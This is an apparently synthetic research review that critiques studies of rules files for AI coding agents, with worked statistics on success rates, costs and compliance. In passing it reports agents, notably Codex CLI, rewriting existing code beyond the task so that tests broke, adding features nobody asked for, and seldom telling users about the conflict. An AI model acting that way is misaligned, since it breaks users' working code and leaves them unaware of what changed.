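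### Why Codex CLI and not the others

Each of the four agents combined a different harness with a different model, so Codex CLI's broad application of the rule could be due to either its harness or its model. Codex CLI had shown a similar tendency in an experiment on outdated rules files. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects whose rules files called for one convention while the existing code used another, then had Claude Code and Codex CLI each add a feature to every project.

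Both agents usually followed the file in new code, Claude Code in 86.4% of its choices and Codex CLI in 93.9%. But in 20 of its 80 runs without further instructions, Codex CLI also changed existing code to follow the file's conventions, and 17 of those rewrites made the project's original tests fail. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and it pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, compared with 2 of 80 for Codex CLI.

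In both experiments, Codex CLI took a rule further than Claude Code did and seldom warned the user about the conflict. Both used the same version of Codex CLI, but Xu and Wu ran it with GPT-6 Sol and Dhuri with GPT-6.1 Sol. Two experiments are too few to establish a general trait, and Claude Code also followed outdated rules at a high rate.

Xu and Wu stopped the rewrites with one sentence, placed in the user's own instruction file, that gave existing code precedence over documentation. Codex CLI's test pass rate rose from 78.8% to 100%. A sentence giving the task precedence over the rules file might have helped in Dhuri's experiment, but nobody has tested one. The rules file already included an instruction to implement exactly what the task asks, and it wasn't enough. Unlike Xu and Wu's sentence, that instruction didn't specify what to do when two sources disagree.

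### Limits, and the benefit that could not appear

Dhuri's registered plan named GPT-5.6 Sol, but the command that started Codex CLI specified no model, so the agent ran its default, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes this model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI released it on 29 September (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*), less than four weeks before the experiment. The experiment therefore tested one new model in one version of Codex CLI, and the finding may not hold for the registered model or for later models.

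In the main comparison, each agent also did each task only once per condition. Codex CLI read the rule the same way in six repositories, so this was not a single accident, but that doesn't show how often it would do so on the same task. The size of the loss depends on the test suites. Each repository has so few tests that one wrong decision about one route can fail most of them. In a large application, the same decision might fail a much smaller share of the tests and still stop customers from using an important feature.

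Dhuri worked alone and judged the agents' messages without a second reader. This affects the count of completion reports more than the scores, which come from automatic tests.

The experiment also could not have shown a benefit from the rules file. Automated checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across the three conditions. Dhuri reviewed them without knowing which condition each came from and judged them all false alarms. Even without the file, the agents had written no bugs of the kinds the checkers covered, so the file had none to prevent. The hidden tests never sent an idempotency key, so an agent could not score higher by checking for one.

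There is evidence that the rule can help. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, had five models write code in a single reply, with and without a nearly identical text that included the same idempotency line. On twelve tasks about repeated requests, automated checkers found 32 problems in the 60 outputs written without the text and 2 in the 60 written with it. Dhuri disclosed having written the book that introduced the text.

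That earlier study did not test whether the code met the task's requirements. A program that required a key from every caller would have counted as an improvement, even if it rejected every request that followed the task's description. The September study could therefore detect only the rule's benefit, and the October experiment only this drawback. Measuring the net effect would need tasks where repeated requests cause real harm, with tests for both that harm and the requested behaviour.

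## Eighteen common coding rules tested one at a time

Dhuri tested a whole rules file at once, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested eighteen ordinary coding rules one at a time in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (April 2026, revised in May). They report that directives such as "follow code style" made Claude Code fail tasks it would otherwise solve, while prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code" helped. They also report that it hardly matters which rules a file contains, as long as it contains some. If the first claim is right, unnoticed losses must be very common, because most rules files tell the agent how to write code. However, the paper's data support both claims much less firmly than its title suggests.

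### Tasks the agent solves about half the time

Zhang and colleagues collected 679 rules files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects that scores each fix with hidden tests.

Many tasks in such a benchmark can't be used to measure a rule's effect, because the agent always solves them or never does. The main experiments therefore used 58 tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs. Zhang and colleagues report that rules made no difference on the remaining tasks, so a gain of ten points on the 58 tasks would be a much smaller gain on the whole benchmark.

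Choosing borderline tasks makes an effect easier to see, but it also makes the scores noisy. If an unchanged agent has a 50% chance on each of 58 tasks, the difference between two of its scores has a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their samples can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

### Random rules and curated rules scored the same

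The first experiment compared seven sources of rules with no rules at all.

| Rules | Success rate | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | | |
| Random | 63.8% | 12 | 4 |
| Curated by experts | 63.8% | 14 | 6 |
| Popular | 60.3% | 18 | 12 |
| Written for a different domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 |
| Written for the matching domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 |
| Shuffled | 56.9% | 13 | 9 |
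| Left in their original format | 56.9% | 15 | 11 |

Random and curated rules each raised the success rate by 13.8 points, or eight tasks. None of the seven gains is statistically significant on its own, and a test across all eight conditions found no significant difference (p = 0.697). Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven scores being above the score without rules. They reason that if rules had no effect, each score would be equally likely to fall above or below that baseline, so the chance of all seven falling above it would be (1/2)⁷, or 0.008.

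That calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, but they all use the same baseline, which came from a single run of each task. If the agent was unlucky in those runs, all seven kinds of rules would look helpful.

The second experiment suggests that the first experiment's score without rules was low by chance. The same agent, again without rules, scored 60.3% on the same 58 tasks, averaged over three runs. Compared with that score, random and curated rules are ahead by two tasks, popular rules are level and the other four kinds are behind. The score without rules differed by 10.3 points between the two experiments, three quarters of the gain that the paper's abstract attributes to rules.

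Zhang and colleagues mention the discrepancy and attribute part of it to run-to-run variation, but they keep 13.8 points as their headline result. Pooling all four runs gives a baseline of 57.8%. The seven kinds of rules averaged 59.6%, so the best estimate of the gain from rules is about two points. The paper's limitations section gives an average gain of 14 points, but that is the gain from the two best kinds. The average across all seven was 9.6 points even against the low baseline.

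### The priming hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar scores to what they call context priming, the idea that a page of structured, on-topic instructions makes the model work more carefully, and that what the instructions say matters little. But random and curated rules would also score equally if neither had any effect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a sharper test, comparing a full rules file with a single sentence such as "follow best practices", but they did not run it. Several other studies have run similar tests by giving models irrelevant text of the same length as the real instructions. If the mere presence of instructions helps, the irrelevant text should help too.

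Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested skills for data cleaning, database queries, statistics and reporting on 56 tasks with nine model configurations. The success rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with a skill about setting up office supplies that had the same layout and almost the same length as the real one. Compared with no skill, the 95% interval for the effect of the office-supplies text ran from a loss of 3.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.6, so any benefit was probably tiny. The models answered in a single reply without tools, so this result may not apply to agents.

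In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models three irrelevant skills each. One model solved one more task than it did without skills, one solved the same number, and the other two solved 7 and 57 fewer. The model that solved 57 fewer was Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 87% to 84% of 1,979 tasks. These models also worked without tools, and most already solved over 90% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement.

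Agents show no clear gain either. Dhuri's neutral file did not improve the average of the four coding agents, although they had almost no room to improve. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hand-written rules from a public collection on two agent frameworks and three benchmarks, using 100 tasks from each benchmark. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had success rates of 49%, 29% and 99% both with and without the rules. On an agent built with OpenAI's software kit, two rates fell by two points and one rose by one. The rules' clearest effect on that agent was to lengthen its code, from about 36 lines per task to 69 on one benchmark. These figures are for the best-performing model only.

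The most similar tasks are four in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* that were borderline for Codex. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs (58%) without a rules file and 5 of 12 (42%) with one. That is only two fewer successes, but priming should have led to more. Priming could still help Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on borderline bug fixes and nowhere else, but a baseline that scored low by chance is a simpler explanation.

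### Up to fifty rules, and five types of rules

The second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50, and the success rate did not clearly rise or fall. The third gave the agent ten rules, either all of one type or a mixture of all types. The agent succeeded on 63.8% of tasks with rules about tools and process, 62.1% with the mixture, 60.3% with safety rules, 56.9% with rules about code style and 53.4% with rules about architecture. The gap between best and worst is six tasks out of 58, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.549).

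The order is still relevant to the paper's main claim. Zhang and colleagues count the prohibitions among their eighteen rules as safety rules, while the process rules cover steps such as reading source files and running tests. If prohibitions were much better than directives, we would expect the safety rules to come first.

### Removing one rule at a time

The claim about prohibitions and directives comes from the fourth experiment. Zhang and colleagues wrote eighteen rules to represent common good practice and gave all of them to the agent, which solved 23 of 35 tasks (65.7%). They then removed one rule at a time and ran the tasks again. They counted a rule as helpful if removing it lowered the success rate by more than five points, and as harmful if removing it raised the rate by more than five points. Seven rules passed this threshold.

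| Rule | Form | Change when removed, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features | Prohibition | −20.0 | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | −8.6 | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | −5.7 | 0.688 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | +8.6 | 0.508 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Directive | +11.4 | 0.289 |
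| Read the existing test files | Directive | +14.3 | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | Directive | +14.3 | 0.180 |

Removing any of the other eleven rules changed the result by one task at most.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares two configurations on the same tasks. The test ignores every task with the same outcome under both configurations and looks only at those that changed. If the rule makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. With *b* tasks lost and *c* tasks gained, and *m* standing for the smaller of the two numbers, the exact p-value is

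p = 2 × [C(*b*+*c*, 0) + C(*b*+*c*, 1) + … + C(*b*+*c*, *m*)] / 2^(*b*+*c*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the refactoring rule, the agent lost seven tasks and gained none. The paper gives only the 20-point drop and the p-value, but no other combination fits both. The chance of seven coin flips all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. For the dependency rule, the figures imply six tasks lost and three gained. Nine coin flips split at least that unevenly about half the time, so the 8.6-point drop is very weak evidence that the rule helped.

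Even the refactoring result needs caution, because it is the most extreme of eighteen. If none of the rules had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.016 or lower could be as high as 25%. A standard correction for eighteen tests would require a p-value below 0.003. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not meet that threshold, so they present the pattern across rules, rather than any single rule, as their main finding.

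The refactoring rule may well still help, because coding agents do tend to change too much. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found that agents given reports of already-fixed bugs made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65% of cases. An instruction to abstain when no fix was needed reduced these edits, but it also made agents leave some broken code alone.

Claude Code's own system prompt contains a similar instruction, which is a reason to doubt an effect as large as 20 points. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, quotes it: "Don't add features, refactor code, or make 'improvements' beyond what was asked". If the version that Zhang and colleagues used already had this line, the agent still had nearly the same instruction after they removed the rule. Repetition might strengthen an instruction, but it would be surprising if the second copy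 made a difference of seven tasks out of 35. One agent in the comparison, Pi, has no such line in its prompt, so repeating the removal test on Pi would show the rule's effect more clearly.

### How much the split depends on the threshold

All three helpful rules were prohibitions and all four harmful ones were directives. Assigning the labels "helpful" and "harmful" to the seven rules at random would produce this exact split one time in 35 (p = 0.029). But the result depends on the five-point threshold.

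Each of the 35 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so the threshold falls between a one-task and a two-task difference. A threshold of ten points leaves only one helpful prohibition and three harmful directives, and a perfect split among four such rules would occur by chance one time in four. Lowering the threshold to include every rule that changed the result at all also weakens the pattern. Three of the five prohibitions and three of the eight directives then count as helpful, and the rest count as harmful.

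The form of a rule is also hard to separate from its content. The three helpful prohibitions are all instructions to leave something alone, which suits a benchmark where a small, precise fix usually passes. Zhang and colleagues accept that such rules might not help on tasks that need broader changes. Their set also contains a directive with much the same content, "Make minimal, targeted changes", and the agent passed one fewer task without it. The rule to preserve backward compatibility counts as a directive, but a developer could also write it as "do not break backward compatibility". It would then be a harmful prohibition, and the p-value for the split would rise from 0.029 to 0.11. Zhang and colleagues did not test any rule in both forms.

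### The same rules used alone

A rule that really helps or harms should usually do so even when it is the agent's only rule. Zhang and colleagues took 17 tasks that the agent had solved without rules and ran them with each of the eighteen rules on its own. Fourteen rules "broke" at least two of the tasks. The worst were "understand full context", "keep functions concise" and "do not install dependencies", which each broke four.

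In the removal test, "do not install dependencies" was the second most helpful rule, and "keep functions concise" made almost no difference. Rules can interact, so a rule might help as part of a set but do harm on its own. However, chance could easily explain the removal result for the dependencies rule and most of the breakages.

Without any rules, the agent failed two of the same 17 tasks when it tried them again. That is a flip rate of 2/17, or 11.8%. Suppose a rule has no effect, and each task has an 11.8% chance of failing anyway. The chance that the rule appears to break two or more tasks is one minus the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one:

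1 − 0.882¹⁷ − 17 × 0.118 × 0.882¹⁶ = 1 − 0.119 − 0.270 = 0.611.

Of eighteen harmless rules, about eleven (18 × 0.611) would therefore break at least two tasks, compared with fourteen in the experiment. Chance alone would produce fourteen or more about one time in nine. The flip rate is a rough estimate from two failures, and if the true rate were 15%, the expected number would be between 13 and 14. Chance would also produce about two rules that break four or more tasks, and the experiment found three.

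Zhang and colleagues call these results suggestive rather than conclusive because of the flip rate. Yet they rely on them to conclude that harm from individual rules does not accumulate and that the distortions partly cancel, since the agent did not collapse under the full set of eighteen rules. If most of the breakages were ordinary variation, the individual rules did little harm that could cancel.

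The full set may also do harm compared with using no rules. On the same 35 tasks, the agent's success rate without rules ranged from 68.6% to 74.3% across five measurements, with an average of 72.0%. With all eighteen rules, it was 65.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as comparable, which is fair for a gap of one to three tasks. But the gain from curated rules in the first experiment does not appear here, and they still advise developers to include rules because "even random or mismatched-domain rules help".

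### The reward-shaping analogy

To explain why prohibitions might be safer, Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the real reward comes only at the end of a task, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, and these can backfire. For example, if a robot in a maze earns a point for each step towards the exit and loses nothing for stepping away from it, the robot can earn points forever by stepping back and forth.

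Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards safely. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising the state is. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns the extra reward

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, a robot that steps forward and back gains some potential and loses the same amount again. More generally, over *T* steps the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s₀*), because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the task, only the starting state matters. The robot can't change where it starts, so the extra rewards don't affect which strategy is best.

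In the analogy, a directive such as "read test files" resembles a careless extra reward because it applies even when reading the tests wouldn't help, and it draws the agent's attention away from the task. A prohibition such as "do not refactor unrelated code" has no effect until the agent is about to refactor something, so Zhang and colleagues consider it closer to safe shaping.

But the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to a rules file, because the file doesn't give the agent a reward and an English sentence has no potential function. A prohibition can rule out the right solution, as a ban on new dependencies does when the only good fix for a bug requires one. Even if the guarantee applied, it would explain only why prohibitions don't harm the best strategy, not why they improve results, as the paper claims.

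Zhang and colleagues drew three predictions from the analogy:

- Rules that matter only in certain situations should do better than rules that apply all the time. The order of the rule types in the third experiment fits this prediction, but the differences were not significant. The rule to read test files is also a process rule, a type the analogy favours, and it was one of the two most harmful rules in the removal test.
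- Beyond some number of rules, the accumulated bias should make performance drop sharply. This prediction failed, since no drop appeared with up to 50 rules.
- The effects of two rules should add up. This held for three of the five pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested.

They conclude that reward shaping is "a generative metaphor rather than a theory", which seems right, given that its clearest prediction failed.

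### Pairs of rules that rescued or spoiled each other

For the third prediction, the agent attempted the 35 tasks with no rules and, for each pair of rules A and B, with A alone, with B alone and with both. If the rules' effects are additive, the success rate with both should equal the rate with A plus the rate with B minus the rate with neither. Zhang and colleagues number the pairs but don't name the rules in them.

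| Pair | No rules | A only | B only | Both | Expected with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.6% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 71.4% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 71.4% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 65.7% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 62.9% | 68.6% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

In pair 1, rule A alone lowered performance by 17 points, but adding rule B restored it to the no-rules level. In pair 0, each rule alone seemed to improve performance a little, but the two together lowered it slightly. Zhang and colleagues call the first effect compensation and the second interference.

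Both could be noise. In the seven removal tests with the largest effects, between six and eleven of the 35 tasks changed outcome from one run to the next. If that much change is ordinary variation, the gap between a pair's actual and expected scores has a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 13 points, because it combines four noisy scores. About two pairs in five would then differ from their expected score by more than ten points, and about that many did.

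Pair 3 gets less attention in the paper because it fits the prediction. Each rule did some harm alone, and with both, the success rate fell by 20 points, from 26 successful tasks to 19. This drop is as large as the effect of removing the refactoring rule, and it shows the accumulation that the paper says does not occur.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, LaPlaca and colleagues, 2026) combined requirements on output format, assigned roles and urgent language. According to the blog post *The Compound Constraint Problem* (2026), the experiment tested 27 combinations and found that instructions which were harmless or even helpful alone did more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. These instructions differ in kind from coding rules, but the result is a reason not to assume that the harms of several rules cancel out.

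### The same rule worded as a directive and as a prohibition

Zhang and colleagues tested one agent with one model on one benchmark, and they call replication with other agents and tasks the most important next step. They cite one outside result, a gain of more than 15% from rules with the coding agent Cline, but it has no bearing on whether prohibitions are better than directives.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a directive and a prohibition that expressed the same rule, a comparison Zhang's rule set lacks. They added the rule to the rules files of 86 tasks from ten repositories and varied only its wording. The directive was to put a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed, and the prohibition was never to add or change a function without the comment. Unlike Zhang, they measured how often the agent followed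 the rule in every function.

Agents followed the prohibition less often than the directive. In Claude Code with Sonnet 5, compliance was 71.6% for the directive and 17.3% for the prohibition. With the open model gpt-oss-120b in another harness, compliance was 6.7% and 0.4%. In Claude Code with Opus 5, the closest match to Zhang's setup, the rates were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A fourth model almost never followed the rule in either form.

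These results don't contradict Zhang's, because they measure compliance rather than success, and the two can differ, as they did for Codex CLI in Dhuri's experiment. If agents often overlook prohibitions, that could be one reason prohibitions seldom do harm, but it can't explain how they would help. The rule in this experiment is also an unusual prohibition, because the agent has to do something extra to obey it.

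*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) similarly found that models seemed to follow instructions to use something more easily than instructions not to use something. Compliance was 9.3 points lower when an instruction went against the model's usual way of writing code. According to *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), Anthropic has advised developers to phrase instructions positively, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues recommend.

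Whether a rule is phrased negatively or positively may matter less than these comparisons suggest. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions that asked for an exact count. One wording with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a positive wording, but another wording with "avoid" made little difference. Moving the key word towards the end of a positive sentence alone lowered compliance by 18.2 points. Most of the apparent effect of negative instructions could therefore come from sentence structure.

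What a prohibition forbids may matter more. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects that restrict contributions from AI. Some agents disclosed that they were AI or checked their work when the rules required it, but none refused a task or handed it to a human, largely because they had opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Even when the prompt quoted the prohibition, three of the four agents never refused. Giving up a task demands far more of an agent than leaving unrelated code alone, so Zhang's three helpful prohibitions may have worked because they required so little.

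Settling the question would require writing a set of rules in both forms, running each task several times, and measuring the success rate with hidden tests. The tasks would also have to be selected separately for each agent. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them, so many of the 58 tasks that suited Claude Code with Opus 4.6 would probably be of little use for testing another agent.

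## Repository guidance files tested on real software issues

Zhang and colleagues tested rules that they had written themselves or taken from other projects. A real rules file describes the project it belongs to, so a more natural test is to remove a project's own file and see whether the agent does better or worse. Gloaguen and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, published such a test in February 2026. In the first version of their paper, they claimed that rules files tend to lower the success rate. That claim spread widely, but they dropped it when they later revised the paper. In both versions, they found that the files made tasks more expensive, probably because the agents followed the instructions in them.

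### Four agents and two sets of tasks

The study paired Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with the small open model Qwen3-30B-Coder. All four models are well behind today's best.

Each agent attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another set from the family of Python issues that Zhang and colleagues used. None of the 11 projects in SWE-bench Lite has a rules file written by its developers, so the agents worked either with no file or with one they generated themselves. Each agent generated its file by running its vendor's recommended set-up command, which makes the agent study the project and write a guide.

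To test guidance files written by developers, Gloaguen and colleagues built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects that had such files. The files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. On this set, the agents worked with no file, a machine-written file or the developers' file. Every agent tried each task once per condition, for about 4,000 runs in all.

Small projects often merge changes with an empty description and no tests, so an AI agent wrote descriptions for all 138 tasks and most of the hidden tests. The researchers checked all of them by hand and loosened the tests for 25 tasks. For one of those tasks, the tests had required a particular error message when any failure would have been correct.

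The careful descriptions may have left less for a rules file to add. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a rules file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Both increases were far larger than the effect of any rules file in the study.

### Success rates with and without a file

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, machine-written | New tasks, no file | New tasks, machine-written | New tasks, developers' |
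|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Machine-written files lowered the average by about 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The p-values come from a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares conditions within matched groups and then combines the results.

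These results don't rule out a loss or gain large enough for a team to care about. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly two points for the average differences on the new tasks, so the data are compatible with anything from a six-point loss to a two-point gain for machine-written files, and from a one-point loss to a six-point gain for developers' files.

The averages also depend heavily on single agents. The four agents made 552 attempts at the new tasks in each condition, and the percentages imply 329 successes without a file, 319 with machine-written files and 342 with the developers' files. With machine-written files, Claude Code had 11 fewer successes than without a file, while the other three agents together had one more. Qwen accounted for 11 of the 13 extra successes with developers' files. Claude Code's fall from 73.2% to 65.2% comes closest to a silent loss in this study,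 but it may be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about four points and comes from one run per task.

The only significant difference Gloaguen and colleagues report is that developers' files outperformed machine-written ones by 7% on average (p = 0.038). That is a relative difference, and the gap in percentage points is only 4.2, from 57.8% to 62.0%. The paper uses the same percent sign for its other changes, which are in points. The p-value is one of four in the analysis, and the paper mentions no correction. A standard correction for four tests would require a value below 0.0125. Developers' files may well be better, but this is modest evidence for it.

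It's also uncertain how much of the developers' files people wrote themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues ran them through an AI-text detector, which rated them much less likely to be machine-written than the agent-generated files. The developers' files were also shorter. This supports describing them as "human-written or edited", which includes files that a developer generated and then corrected.

### What the first version claimed

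In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that rules files "tend to reduce task success rates". On their laboratory's website, they made the stronger claim that the files "generally reduce" those rates. In the revised abstract, they made the weaker claim that the files do "not generally improve" success.

The first claim reached developers through reports such as InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding*, published in March 2026. The article opens with the statement that the files "may often hinder AI coding agents", but later reports a 3% fall with machine-written files and a 4% rise with human-written ones. The 4% rise does not fit a general claim that rules files hinder agents.

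Those two figures seem to differ from the revised −2 and +2.4, but they may come from the same runs. From a baseline of 59.6%, a fall of 1.8 points is a relative fall of 3%, and a rise of 2.4 points is a relative rise of 4%. If that explains the difference, the revision changed the units and the conclusion, but the results stayed much the same.

The date of the revision is less certain than that of the first version. It was probably out by July 2026, when *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* summarised the study as finding no significant effect on correctness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a practitioners' guide from August 2026, lists both studies under "null or conflicting result", which is a fair label for the revised paper.

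### Why obeyed instructions cost money

Suppose the online shop's rules file tells the agent to run the full test suite and a style checker after every change. The agent then does both even when it is correcting a spelling mistake on a button. Neither is likely to help with the spelling, and each adds output that the model must read on every later turn.

Records of the agents' actions show that they followed the rules files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. So the lack of improvement can't be because agents ignored the files.

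Agents ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files when they had a guidance file, whether a machine or a developer had written it. Machine-written files added an average of 2.5 steps per task on SWE-bench Lite and 3.9 on the new tasks. With these files, GPT-5.2 also used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite and 14% more on the new tasks, while GPT-5.1 mini used 14% and 10% more. With developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens, but GPT-5.1 mini used only 2% more.

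Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the additional instructions make the tasks harder, since these models reason for longer on harder tasks. A model might also reason for longer because it has more instructions to consider. Either way, the extra tokens cost money. The average cost of one of the new tasks changed as follows.

| Agent | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
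| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Machine-written files raised costs by an average of 23% on this benchmark and 20% on SWE-bench Lite. Developers' files raised them by an average of 19%. GPT-5.2's costs rose by 42% with developers' files, although InfoQ gives 19% as the maximum. All of these average increases are statistically significant, unlike the changes in success.

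Gloaguen and colleagues removed one section at a time from the machine-written files and reran GPT-5.2 to find out which instructions cost the most. Without the section on testing, tasks cost 21% less on the new set and 16% less on SWE-bench Lite. Success fell by 1.4 points on the new set and rose by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was significant. Much of the money therefore went on testing that did not measurably change whether the hidden tests passed.

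The size of the increase varies. Dhuri found that a 278-word file raised Claude Code's costs by only about 4%, or three cents on a three-step task that cost 78 cents without it. A neutral file of the same length cost about the same, so the rules themselves added almost nothing. Dhuri's repositories were tiny, which probably left Claude Code little extra to search or test. Codex, which added idempotency keys nobody had asked for, used about 24,000 more tokens per task with the rules than with the neutral file.

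### Overviews that did not speed up the search

Vendors often recommend that a rules file describe how the project is organised, so that the agent can go straight to the right code. Nearly all the files written by Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen had such an overview, as did 8 of the 12 written by developers.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by counting the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited any file the original developers changed for the same task. Rules files did not meaningfully reduce that number. It rose for GPT-5.1 mini, partly because the agent searched for the rules file and read it, sometimes several times, even though the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

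This count is good evidence that overviews don't help agents find their first relevant file. It is weaker evidence on whether they help with anything else, such as seeing how two parts of a program fit together. In the removal experiment, GPT-5.2 solved eight fewer of the new tasks (5.8 percentage points) without the overview section. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15), and there was almost none on SWE-bench Lite. Still, it is a reason not to treat overviews as proven useless.

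### When the file contains something new

A machine-written file mostly summarizes what the agent could have read in the project. Gloaguen and colleagues checked whether this explains why such files don't help. They generated the files as before, deleted the project's other documentation and example code, and then reran three of the agents, leaving out Claude Code because of its cost.

Without the documentation, machine-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. This fits the explanation, because the machine-written files now contained information that was missing from the rest of the project. It may also explain why some developers report large improvements after adding a file, since many small projects have hardly any documentation.

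Using a better model to write the file did not reliably help. Files written by GPT-5.2 raised the other agents' success by about 2% on SWE-bench Lite and lowered it by about 3% on the new tasks. Changing the prompt used to generate the file made no consistent difference either. If the problem is that the file repeats information already in the project, a more capable model working from the same project can't do much about it.

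In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) gave agents nothing but a rules file and had them rebuild five small Python libraries from scratch. They tried every combination of five types of content in the file, then ran the libraries' original tests on the results. None of the versions built by the open model Gemma 4 passed all the tests, and only 13% of those built by GPT-5.4 did. Descriptions of functions gave Gemma 4 the most partial passes, while step-by-step instructions for rebuilding the library gave GPT-5.4 the most full passes. Including all five types did not reliably help. What the file should contain therefore depends on the model, even when the file is the agent's only source of information.

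The most valuable content may be knowledge recorded nowhere else in the project. A developer quoted by InfoQ argues that this is the main use of AGENTS.md files, and that such knowledge is common in private company code but rare in the open-source projects that researchers study. This is plausible, and the experiment with deleted documentation is consistent with it, but nobody in these studies tested private code. Another developer says a CLAUDE.md file helped new colleagues, a benefit that agent benchmarks would not measure.

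### A study that found faster runs

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (January 2026). They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output tokens fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440.

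Both differences were statistically significant, but output was only a small part of what the model processed. Median input was about 117,000 tokens without the file and 121,000 with it, so total usage did not change significantly. Most of the reduction in output came from a few very long runs that became shorter, while the reduction in time was spread across more runs.

Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the agent's code changes worked. They inspected 50 outputs to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt at the task, which rules out empty or random edits but not wrong ones. An agent can also finish sooner because it skips necessary checks. The study therefore supports the claim that a rules file can make Codex faster, but it does not show whether Codex solved as many tasks with the file as without it.

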